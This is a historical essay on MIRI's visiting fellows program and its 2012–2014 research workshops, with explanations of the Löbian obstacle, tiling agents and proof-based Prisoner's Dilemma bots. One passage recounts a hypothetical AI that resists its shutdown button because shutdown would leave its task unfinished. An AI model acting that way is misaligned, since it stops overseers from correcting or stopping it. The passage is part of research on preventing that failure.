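By the institute's own estimates, a researcher cost $2,400 a month and a conference paper took 1.25 months to write. At those rates, $15,000 a month would have supported about six researchers, who could have written about five papers a month, or some sixty a year. Nobody expected that many, because fellows also built websites, helped with the Singularity Summit and did whatever else needed doing. Even so, the handful of papers they produced in two years was far below that rate.

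The staff also said that the program had brought interesting people to the institute for a few months at a time, and that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". They gave no figures, but two of the five listed sponsors of the 2010 challenge, Jonsson and Nelson, had been fellows, which offers some support for the claim about donations. Blume had also planned to take a software job and pay for other people's food and housing.

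It is hard to say how much of this money the program brought in. The list of sponsors doesn't show how much each man gave, and some would have given without the program, since people willing to spend their holidays working for the institute were already likely donors. If the claim is right, though, the program was a cheap way to try out many people, even if few turned out to be researchers.

By then the fellows had moved towards more theoretical questions. The staff said they were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Murray added that they had been revising updateless decision theory and trying to formalise it. In this theory, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows the rule that would have looked best before it observed anything, rather than choosing afresh after each observation.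 This work was much closer to the theory Yudkowsky needed than most of the earlier papers, but the fellows had little time left to finish it.

### The end of the program

Murray told Karnofsky that the "current incarnation" of the program would end at the end of March 2011 and that a Rationality Boot Camp would follow, from the first week of June to mid-August. Murray gave no reason for the change.

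A shortage of money probably doesn't explain why the program ended. The staff estimated that the institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, at least as much as it spent, although $250,000 of that income came from Peter Thiel. They also said they had no immediate plans that required more funding. In January 2012, Karnofsky commented under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he had taken them to mean the institute had no room for more money, but that its representatives had since implied otherwise.

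A change of priorities fits the evidence better. The institute had housed people hoping they would find useful work, and many had struggled to. Blume had wanted the program to do more to make people disciplined and productive. A boot camp could teach everyone the same skills over one summer, and it suited an institute whose best-known work was about rationality. The camps also took up staff time. Shulman mentioned that Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser had to divide their time between the camps and a set of introductory web pages that the institute had promised in the 2010 challenge.

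In May 2012 the institute announced the formal establishment of the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that would take over all the institute's training in rationality and teach people to reason and make decisions better. The center could continue to attract and train able people while the institute concentrated on research.

Individual volunteers still came after the fellows program closed. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Muehlhauser began as an intern in April 2011, just after the program's last month, and was executive director by November. Colthurst spent his month at the institute before the program closed, in the summer of 2010, and helped prepare that August's Summit.

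### Muehlhauser's reorganisation

Muehlhauser had no management experience. He later described his method in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*: read what experts recommend, ask people who have solved the problem before, and do what they say. When he called the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The institute acquired a donor database and a strategic plan, and began publishing monthly progress reports. Amy Willey, who had uncovered the 2009 theft, had already consolidated the institute's bank accounts and arranged for several people to check them.

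Yudkowsky said these improvements required more funding than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". Many of the improvements cost very little, he said, and others cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later visiting fellows.

Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, so he had left that to others and worked on the Sequences and on his research with Marcello Herreshoff. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept the institute going long enough to take a chance on Muehlhauser before anyone knew he would become its director.

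The managers of the fellows program were trying to turn volunteers into researchers at an institute that did not yet keep a list of its donors. One commenter remembered that Salamon, while she was in charge, read beginners' guides to management and productivity and applied them. She seems to have worked hard at the job, but had nobody experienced to learn it from.

### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He had told the staff in the 2011 interview what would change his mind. The institute claimed to have people with rare insight, so he wanted to see them do something many others had tried and failed to do. Patents, products and publications would have counted, although he doubted the relevance of the institute's existing philosophy papers.

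The staff had replied that their attempt to publish in academic journals was a test of this kind. They also said that the institute had little to show because it had changed direction so often. Yudkowsky, for example, had been designing a programming language, Flare, but dropped it when he decided it solved the wrong problem. The staff were warier of patents and commercial products, because a useful advance might help somebody else build a dangerous AI first. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as software for speech recognition or translation, but the staff did not agree that these would be worth the risk.

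He thought the record was still poor in 2012. His assessment of the team, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, made several charges:

- The institute published little for the number of people it employed.
- Its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI or the theory of Friendliness.
- It had no clear goals by which outsiders could measure its progress. The new strategic plan and monthly reports helped, but contained vague aims such as publishing more papers.
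- Its staff and supporters believed that they were unusually rational without good evidence, and this could make them too ready to hire people who shared their assumptions.
- The theft of 2009 had cost it more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget, which suggested poor hiring or weak financial controls.

The charge about hiring applies most directly to the fellows. The institute recruited them from the readers of Yudkowsky's essays, and its points system rewarded popularity with other readers. This could easily favour people who already agreed with the staff over people who might have found the mistakes in their work. A critic raised a similar difficulty in the 2011 discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*. Yudkowsky said that building Friendly AI depended mostly on a rigorous understanding of AI in general. The critic argued that, if so, ordinary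 AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work by the institute, and they were not doing so.

Karnofsky's test was demanding for such a new subject. A person could be very good at the theory of self-modifying agents and still have no patents, and building a translation program would have taken time away from that theory. His complaint about low output is harder to answer, because there he was judging the institute by the work it had chosen for itself. Shulman had said much the same about the papers from the challenge a year earlier.

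After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. Karnofsky considered this admission a significant point in the institute's favour. He also had a good impression of its new leaders and said he would not be surprised to see some improvement. Muehlhauser replied at length in July, and Yudkowsky also wrote a response.

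Other readers were more forgiving. One who had worked with several charities in the Wikimedia movement said that small groups often take years to become professional organisations, and that the people involved always feel stupid afterwards. Another wanted the institute to prove its competence with mathematics. Karnofsky had suggested building AI as a tool that would present plans and leave the decisions to people. The reader proposed that the institute turn its objection into a theorem, that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and have experts review the proof. If the institute could not find a proof, Karnofsky's doubts about the team would look stronger. Yudkowsky answered that he did not believe the statement in that form. He thought the mathematics of a safe tool would be hardly any easier to get right than that of a safe agent.

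That summer the institute was already looking for a way to present its research as a set of technical questions. *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* described a plan to write up the unsolved problems, and one reader said the institute should do this sort of thing more often. A mathematician could work on a well-stated problem for a week without joining the institute or moving into a shared house, and in November 2012 the institute invited a few mathematicians to do so.

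## How the research workshops were run and who attended

The first workshop took place in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012. The only four attendees were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. Herreshoff, now at Google, had worked with Yudkowsky in earlier summers. They spent the eight days on the Löbian obstacle. This is the problem that, because of Löb's theorem, an agent that relies on proofs has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

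Workshop guests came for about a week and worked on mathematics, whereas visiting fellows had moved into a shared house, often for months, and then looked for something useful to do. Because guests could keep their jobs or their places in graduate school, the institute could approach people who would never have moved to Santa Clara. It also found out quickly whether guests could do the mathematics, which it had never learned about fellows by having them proofread or maintain the network.

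Muehlhauser told Karnofsky and two other critics in October 2013 that MIRI had been busy for most of its history with strategy research, community-building and rationality training, according to a transcript that MIRI (2014) published. He said he had been able to switch its focus to technical research at the beginning of 2013 because the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute now did much of that other work.

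### Finding the problems and the people

Someone had to prepare a problem before newcomers could work on it for a week, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had done this for the Löbian obstacle. They did the original research, then refined it with Bárász and Christiano at the first workshop and again at the second. Yudkowsky announced their draft paper on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The draft was about 20,000 words long and meant for mathematicians. Yudkowsky guessed that stating the obstacle clearly had been about half the work of solving it.

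Few of his other problems were as well defined. At the September 2013 workshop on decision theory, participants spent some of their time brainstorming "well-posed problems" to work on.

Muehlhauser organised the workshops with Louie Helm and Malo Bourgon. He also approached technical people who might want to come. Most guests were probably recruited this way, but when MIRI announced the July 2013 workshop, it also invited anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply. It asked people who couldn't make the dates to apply too, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly.

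A strong mathematics background was a much stricter requirement than Salamon had set for the visiting fellows. The open call doesn't seem to have brought anyone to the July workshop. MIRI had already confirmed eight people when it published the announcement, and the same eight attended. The call may still have given MIRI candidates for later workshops.

By the second half of 2013, MIRI was announcing workshops months in advance. It announced the December workshop on 24 July, almost five months ahead, with some participants already confirmed (MIRI 2013), and the November workshop in Oxford on 30 August, twelve weeks ahead (MIRI 2013). Academics who had teaching to arrange would have needed that much notice.

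### From the first day to the write-up

The April 2013 workshop is the only one with a published schedule, and it was unusually long. MIRI later described it as a three-week workshop with twelve participants, but most of them weren't there for the full three weeks. In its March announcement, MIRI said that eight new people would join the original four from 3 to 11 April, and that the original four would then continue by themselves until 24 April. MIRI later wrote that the twelve had been "coming in and out".

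During the first part, the newcomers could choose among several problems. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, had already studied how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, and the group extended his work into a paper. Others improved an approach to the Löbian obstacle by Benya Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna. This was a good way to test possible colleagues, because guests brought their own ideas and the others spent days trying to improve them.

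The workshops' results were published slowly. In October 2013, Christiano was still turning the main result of the November 2012 workshop into a journal article, although a draft had been available for months and he had just given a talk on it at Harvard. In *Research Workshops*, its list of past events, MIRI describes results from the April, July and September 2013 workshops as still being written up.

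Short informal posts filled some of the gap. After the July workshop, Abram Demski, a participant from the University of Southern California, posted his thoughts on LessWrong. A reader asked whether a theorem that another participant, Will Sawin, had proved at the workshop was a special case of one published in 1982. Demski thought it probably wasn't, and another reader gave a technical reason to agree. Sceptics of Yudkowsky's decision theory had no such chance in 2009, because he had published only an outline.

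In December 2013 the participants changed how they worked by setting aside time, during the workshop and in the days just after it, to write up their results while these "still feel fresh and exciting", as Fallenstein explained on LessWrong in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. Fallenstein's post appeared the week after the workshop and described the seven short write-ups they finished as quick and somewhat dirty. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, who took part, wrote a blog post introducing the two main themes, one of which was how to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

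The post reached some of the people MIRI wanted. One reader pointed out he had already written an article on the same kind of problem, and a participant replied that the article touched on many of the issues they had been considering. Another reader donated $300.

MIRI's announcements and list of past events don't give the cost of any workshop, so the workshops can be compared with the fellows program in people's time but not in dollars. If everyone stayed for all the days planned, the seven workshops took 32, 160, 56, 77, 77, 91 and 81 person-days, or 574 in total, including Yudkowsky's. The fifteen people in the Santa Clara house would have used as many in 38 days. A person-day at a workshop probably cost more than one in the house, since some guests flew across an ocean for a single week, but there were far fewer workshop days to pay for.

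### Who came, and who came back

The table follows MIRI's list. The headcounts include Yudkowsky, who attended all seven workshops, and the last column counts people at their first workshop.

| Dates | Place | Main topic | People | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | The Löbian obstacle | 4 | 4 |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | Several problems, including the Löbian obstacle and cooperation between programs | 12 | 8 |
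| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | The Löbian obstacle; probabilities for logical statements | 8 | 3 |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | Decision theory | 11 | 8 |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilities for logical statements | 11 | 6 |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | The Löbian obstacle; logic combined with probability | 13 | 6 |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | Various problems in Friendly AI | 9 | 0 |

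The headcounts add up to 68, but only 35 different people attended, because many came more than once. Without counting Yudkowsky, 34 guests attended a total of 61 times.

Fourteen of the 34 guests, or 41 per cent, came back at least once. Christiano and Fallenstein each came five times, Herreshoff and Bárász four times, and LaVictoire, Qiaochu Yuan and Nisan Stiennon three times. These seven and Yudkowsky account for exactly half of all attendances. The same eight people attended in May 2014, along with Nate Soares, a Google employee who had first come the previous December.

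Early guests were much more likely to return. Nine of the 11 who first came in November 2012 or April 2013 attended again, compared with five of the 23 who started later. Later guests had fewer workshops left to attend, and the last one was open only to people who had attended before. MIRI was also trying out more people by then, so it may have invited fewer of them back. It had a stable group of about eight people within eighteen months.

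MIRI later held separate workshops for newcomers and returning participants. In 2015 it ran six three-day introductory workshops, where it presented open problems to people from different backgrounds. In 2016 it reused the old name, Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, for two three-day meetings, which were mainly for people who had attended before.

Of the 34 guests, 26 were at universities or research institutes when they first attended a workshop, five were at Google, and three were independent. The Google employees came to do mathematics, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2009 remark that the institute wasn't ready for engineers.

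An academic post doesn't tell us how someone had come across MIRI, since a doctoral student could also be a LessWrong regular. At least three guests were already working on AI risk: Herreshoff, and Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from the Future of Humanity Institute. At least nine others had written on LessWrong before their first workshop:

- Paul Christiano
- Wei Dai
- Abram Demski
- Benya Fallenstein
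- Patrick LaVictoire
- Vladimir Slepnev
- Nate Soares
- Jacob Steinhardt
- Qiaochu Yuan

That leaves 22 guests, of whom 18 came from universities or research institutes. At most 18 were therefore academics with no earlier ties, and the true number is lower. Andrew Critch, for example, is one of the 18, but he was working at CFAR by the summer after his first workshop, so he was probably already familiar with MIRI in April. The guests most likely to have had no earlier ties came to the Oxford and December workshops, including the philosophers Gregory Wheeler and Catrin Campbell-Moore from Munich and the mathematicians Nate Ackerman and Jeremy Hahn from Harvard.

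Yudkowsky's essays and fiction were still bringing people to MIRI after the workshops began. In 2013 Muehlhauser said that he asked newly useful people, such as donors and workshop participants, how they had found MIRI and come to care about its work. The most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. His count included donors, so it doesn't show how many mathematicians came this way. The workshops gave MIRI a better way to pick out mathematicians from the audience Yudkowsky had already built, and a way to meet some people outside it.

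### Did logic problems bring people to Friendly AI?

The draft paper on the Löbian obstacle started an argument on LessWrong about whether this kind of work would recruit the right people. Kaj Sotala had worried that people interested in AI risk would drift away if they had nothing technical to do, but a sceptic thought the worry was unwarranted.

Someone at MIRI asked whether the sceptic's mind would be changed by examples of people who had expressed interest, found no technical problems to work on and "wandered off" to something that felt more real. He hadn't written down their names, but thought he might be able to reconstruct a list. A doctoral student then said this described him two years earlier, before he committed to finishing his doctorate, and added "Oops". The person from MIRI told him not to feel too bad, because at that time MIRI had no technical research program for him to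 join. The student said he regretted it for a different reason. He had enjoyed being able to tell ordinary people what he worked on, but the work felt shallow once the novelty wore off.

The sceptic didn't doubt that people had left, but gave three reasons for thinking Sotala was wrong. It wasn't clear to him that offering people problems in mathematical logic would get them to work on Friendly AI, because the logic seemed far removed from what Friendly AI would need. He also thought people who cared about AI safety wouldn't forget about it just because they had no good problems yet. And he thought others would take up the subject without MIRI's encouragement once AI was closer, which he was confident would take more than twenty years.

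Another reader, a donor who hoped to contribute research himself, replied to the second of these reasons. He wrote that people who go into a different field build up skills there until they would lose too much by switching back. He was glad that MIRI was making its problems available to outsiders.

The accounts of people leaving and the donor's argument make a good case that MIRI needed some technical problems to offer, but they answer the sceptic's first point less well. Someone who leaves because there is nothing to work on might stay for a problem in logic, but he might then care more about the logic than about Friendly AI. The sceptic suspected something similar of the people who already thought the research was useful. They might be drawn by Yudkowsky's impressiveness, the sense of community, the interesting problems, or the lack of any other obvious way to reduce existential risk, all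 of which are also reasons to enjoy a week at a workshop.

The donor replied that the logic problems were problems of Friendly AI. He argued that people need a theory of correct reasoning to build a machine that reasons, and that a machine that improves itself needs one too, because it has to reason about its own reasoning. No existing formal theory allowed this without a loss of power. The sceptic objected that people can build something without fully understanding it, just as someone can make a working window shade without knowing how it blocks light. He added that humans reason well without using mathematical logic, and he didn't see why logic was a better starting point than game theory or neural networks.

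The window shade is a poor comparison because its maker can see whether it works, and a failed shade does little harm. A machine that rewrites itself could pass every test and still change its goals later. This shows only that some theory would be valuable, but the sceptic had asked why it should be a theory in mathematical logic. Another critic, commenting under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, thought that logic clouded the issues and that most of MIRI's problems were prerequisites for any kind of AI. He expected people to solve them as a side effect of more fundamental research. If he was right, mathematicians who solved them at a workshop would be working on AI in general, whatever their reasons for coming to Berkeley.

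### What MIRI hoped the workshops would do

At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky raised the same question of whether MIRI was attracting the right community. Besides Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, the meeting included Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

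Yudkowsky said the mission was to make AI friendly, since civilisation didn't seem to be managing it. The strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find the money to pay them, and workshops were one of the tactics. He said he wanted people who would do the research themselves rather than influence someone else's AI project, because he doubted that a finished system could be made safe by handing its builders a set of results.

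Muehlhauser hoped that people drawn in by the technical work would think about strategy too. He thought such work attracted the most intelligent people more easily than strategy research did, and got more attention from academics. He was starting a reading group with some workshop participants on a draft of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on what very capable AI might do and how people could control it. A LessWrong reader objected to part of Muehlhauser's reasoning, saying that it might be easier to interest academics in the mathematics, but that this didn't make it more valuable.

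Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the best people to attract, since the problem might require different skills. Karnofsky thought MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI, such as Steinhardt's colleagues, and less with whichever academics would pay attention. In his view, the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and needed a large and varied community like the one that works on string theory. Muehlhauser was surprised by the dispute and said he thought engaging academics was a large part of his job.

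If MIRI had followed the critics' advice, it would have approached different people, but it would also have needed a problem to show them. Yudkowsky admitted that the Löbian obstacle might not stand in the way of AI, since a future theory might avoid it or someone might find a simple solution. He valued it because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on", and he found it extremely difficult to separate out any such part of Friendly AI. MIRI had therefore chosen the Löbian obstacle, its most prominent workshop problem, partly because it helped people get started.

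Steinhardt had missed this even though he had spent time at a workshop. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle was not a big one, and thought he meant a small obstacle that somebody would still have to overcome. He had only skimmed the paper, in which Yudkowsky gave an example of how an AI might avoid the problem altogether. If Steinhardt could misunderstand why he had been working on the problem, other guests could have done the same, so the sceptic on LessWrong was at least partly right about people who come for the logic.

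Steinhardt and Amodei thought Yudkowsky was doing too much preparation. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting's disagreements, they believed a description of a problem in ordinary English would be enough, since academics are trained to turn problems they understand into mathematics. Yudkowsky said he treasured people who could do this but wouldn't rely on finding them. He expected to have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before he could hand it to anyone else.

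They tested this, more or less by accident, during the meeting. Yudkowsky posed the problem, in plain words, of describing an AI that can modify itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads a signal and must stop if the signal is ever a one. Yudkowsky said this missed the point. An AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks has a reason to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown would leave it with a shorter stack. He wanted an AI that pursues a goal like this without stopping a person from pressing the button.

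After several more attempts, Steinhardt understood the problem. He said it wasn't the right one to work on yet, because it depended on other problems, such as how an AI should reason about its own place in the world. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded as though the problem wasn't crisp enough.

The exchange gives both sides some support. A capable computer scientist needed a long conversation with Yudkowsky to learn what the problem was, so a short description on a website would probably have led people to solve the wrong problem. But he came to understand it without Yudkowsky solving half of it first, and he could say what he would try next. Workshops allow this sort of conversation, so MIRI might have been able to bring a wider range of problems to them, and less finished ones, than Yudkowsky supposed.

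Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about how to judge newcomers. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI rarely asked how their designs could fail, as a computer security expert would. He thought that Fallenstein, who had been working on the problem for many weeks, might be developing this skill, but he wanted to see evidence first. Steinhardt advised him to ignore the quality of a person's proposals for at least the first hundred hours and to look for more general abilities. Even at ten hours a day, a seven-day workshop gives a newcomer only seventy hours. By Steinhardt's standard, one workshop was long enough to judge somebody's mathematical ability but too short to judge whether he would be good at Friendly AI, so guests who returned for more workshops could be judged more fairly.

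Steinhardt returned to the subject in January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) summarised. People at MIRI often blamed its difficulties with outsiders on the number of steps in the argument, but Steinhardt thought that differences in culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle. To interest other researchers, he would start from the harm that badly engineered systems can do, then say that as people come to rely on more autonomous systems, somebody needs to work out how to prevent unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar introduction, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about presenting the work that way.

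## Workshop results that rest on Löb's theorem

Two papers came out of the April 2013 workshop, and both depend on Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft is about a problem the theorem causes for machines that rewrite themselves. The other paper uses the theorem to solve a problem about programs that play a game against each other.

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code formulas and proofs as numbers, so a system like this can make claims about its own proofs. Write *S* ⊢ φ for "the system *S* proves φ", and □φ for the formula in *S* that claims *S* has a proof of φ. In this notation, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the theorem as:

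> If *S* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *S* ⊢ φ.

In words, if *S* can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then *S* can prove φ. *S* can therefore prove this condition only for statements it can already prove, even though anyone who trusts *S* would accept it for every φ.

Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then we can add "φ is false" to *S* as an axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that *S* has no proof of φ, since φ would otherwise be true. This implies that the enlarged system is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so *S* must prove φ.

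### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action *b* only after proving, in some theory *T*, that *b* leads to its goal *G*. If everything *T* proves is true, every action the agent takes leads to *G*. One action it could take is to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with a theory *T*′.

The agent must prove that whatever its successor does will lead to *G*. It can't go through the successor's actions one at a time, because if it could predict them all it would have little use for a cleverer successor. It does know that the successor will do *b* only after proving *b* → *G*. So it needs to get from "*T*′ proves it" to "it is true":

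> *T* ⊢ □′(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*), for every action *b*,

where □′ means provable in *T*′. If the successor uses the same theory, □′ is just □, and this is the condition in Löb's theorem. *T* therefore proves *b* → *G* for every *b*. The agent could prove that any action at all achieves its goal, including smashing its own hardware. If *T* vouched for all of its theorems in this way, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A proof-based agent with a sound theory therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

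An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. If Peano arithmetic is level 0, each higher level can add axioms stating that everything provable at the level below is true. An agent at level 100 can then trust a successor at level 99, which can trust one at level 98. After a hundred rewrites, the machine has only Peano arithmetic and can't approve another. Starting at a higher level only delays this. The machine also loses mathematical power with each rewrite, which is strange for self-improvement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle as a sequence of agents in which each can prove strictly less than the one before.

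*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers another way out, letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. That might be a sensible precaution, but the machine could then never improve the part that makes its decisions.

### Tiling agents

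Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that would approve successors very much like themselves. They called these tiling agents because the same design repeats like tiles on a floor.

One of their constructions replaces the finite countdown with an infinite one. It uses theories *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. No theory has to prove this about itself, and there is never a last agent that can't approve a successor. Unfortunately, Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements about the whole numbers.

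Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein showed that every infinite sequence of this kind has the same defect. They had been thinking about agents whose goal is to press a button at least once, with no deadline. Each agent proves that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it leaves the job to the successor, and no agent ever presses it.

The infinite descent was also less new than it would have seemed to LessWrong readers. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that the logician Albert Visser built a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves every instance of a soundness principle for the next. His theories are also unsound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's contribution was to connect this sort of logic to machines that build other machines.

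Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent and its successor use exactly the same theory. In outline, it adds to arithmetic a symbol *K*, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and a rule:

> If *K* > 0, then □φ(*K*) → φ(*K* − 1).

Whatever the theory proves about *K* is therefore true of *K* − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the statement after the arrow is slightly weaker than the one in the box.

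Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen for *K* steps. An agent considering whether to build a successor can reason as follows. If *K* is 0, there is nothing to prove. If *K* is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for *K* steps, and the rule then makes the action safe for *K* − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one safe step, which brings the total back to *K*. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way. Because the argument works for any *K*, an outside observer can conclude that the machines stay safe indefinitely.

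The agent itself can't draw that last conclusion, because it trusts its successor only about *K* − 1. The method also works much better for goals of avoiding something than for goals of achieving something. If the goal is to cure a disease within *K* steps, the agent has to consider the case where *K* is 0, and it can't prove that it has already cured the disease. MIRI doesn't describe how the April guests improved the method.

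In December 2013 Nate Soares published *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* on LessWrong, a guide to the tiling paper with a list of typos and suggestions for the authors. He attended his first workshop the same month. Because the problem was already written down, he could show what he could do with the material, an opportunity no visiting fellow had in 2009.

### What the December workshop repaired

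In December 2013 Christiano and Fallenstein found a way to keep the infinite descent and get rid of the false theorems. They asked for less trust. In their sequence, each theory proves only that the next one is consistent:

> *T*ₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if ψ(*n*), then *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Here ψ(*n*) means that the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check will confirm ψ(*n*) for any particular *n*, so each *T*ₙ proves that its successor is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*, which prevents the theories from proving their own consistency.

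The proof that *T*₀ is consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is not. Some smallest number *n* then codes a contradiction, so the special axiom in *T*ₙ has no effect and *T*ₙ is just arithmetic. Each earlier theory, back to *T*₀, is arithmetic plus the claim that the next theory is consistent. ZFC proves that, under this supposition, all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if *T*₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose *T*₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this, and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, *T*₀ is too.

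For some goals, the successor's theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose the goal is that a certain event never happens, and a finite calculation can check whether it has happened by a given time. If the theory wrongly proved that the event would never happen, the calculation would also yield a proof in that theory that the event does happen, so the theory would be inconsistent. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a computer could simulate the world.

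This result also partly answers the complaint about ever weaker successors. Each theory still proves a little less than the one before, but Fallenstein showed that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. Fallenstein guessed that the whole sequence shared the same ordinal but had not had time to check.

Here too, logicians had proved the result earlier. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the theorem that there is a computable sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Fallenstein's note mentions earlier work by Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Yudkowsky and unnamed others, but not that of Friedman, Smoryński or Solovay. The note adds the use of such a sequence for tiling agents.

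Łełyk and Walsh also report that computable sequences exist for 1-consistency, a stronger form of trust that would cover goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer", but not for the next form, 2-consistency. A designer who wanted an endless chain of agents with sound theories, each trusting the next about more complicated claims of that sort, could not use a computable list of theories.

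Another December write-up dealt with a technical gap in the tiling paper, which defines some of its theories in terms of the next theory in the sequence. Such a circular definition might fit no sequence of theories or several. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits. Stiennon added that the result "might already be in the literature".

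That caution was reasonable. In a debate on LessWrong, Fallenstein admitted that the July group had stumbled because it didn't know the logician Haim Gaifman's earlier work well enough, and called this an avoidable failure. Rediscoveries reduce the workshops' value as research in logic, but they matter less for hiring, because people who can independently prove a theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay in a week clearly have the mathematical ability MIRI was looking for. They might have done something newer if somebody had searched the literature first.

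MIRI says less about the results of the May 2014 workshop, which led to at least one technical report.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Barasz and colleagues quote a version by the game theorist J. V. Howard in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The table adds the usual values of 3 and 0 for the other two outcomes. The first number in each cell is the row player's score.

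| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so in the standard analysis both players defect and get 1 each. Some writers objected that two perfectly rational players in the same position would reason alike and should therefore both cooperate. In the 1980s Howard and R. Preston McAfee made this idea precise by replacing the players with programs that can read each other's code. Both described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two such programs are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

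This kind of cooperation breaks easily. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that both try this will simulate each other forever.

FairBot instead looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each would do whatever the other did.

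Löb's theorem gives the answer. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By the definition of FairBot, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, which stopped an agent from trusting its successor, here makes mutual cooperation provable. It favours cooperation because FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects only if it fails to find one. The two programs don't need to be identical, and can even be written in different programming languages.

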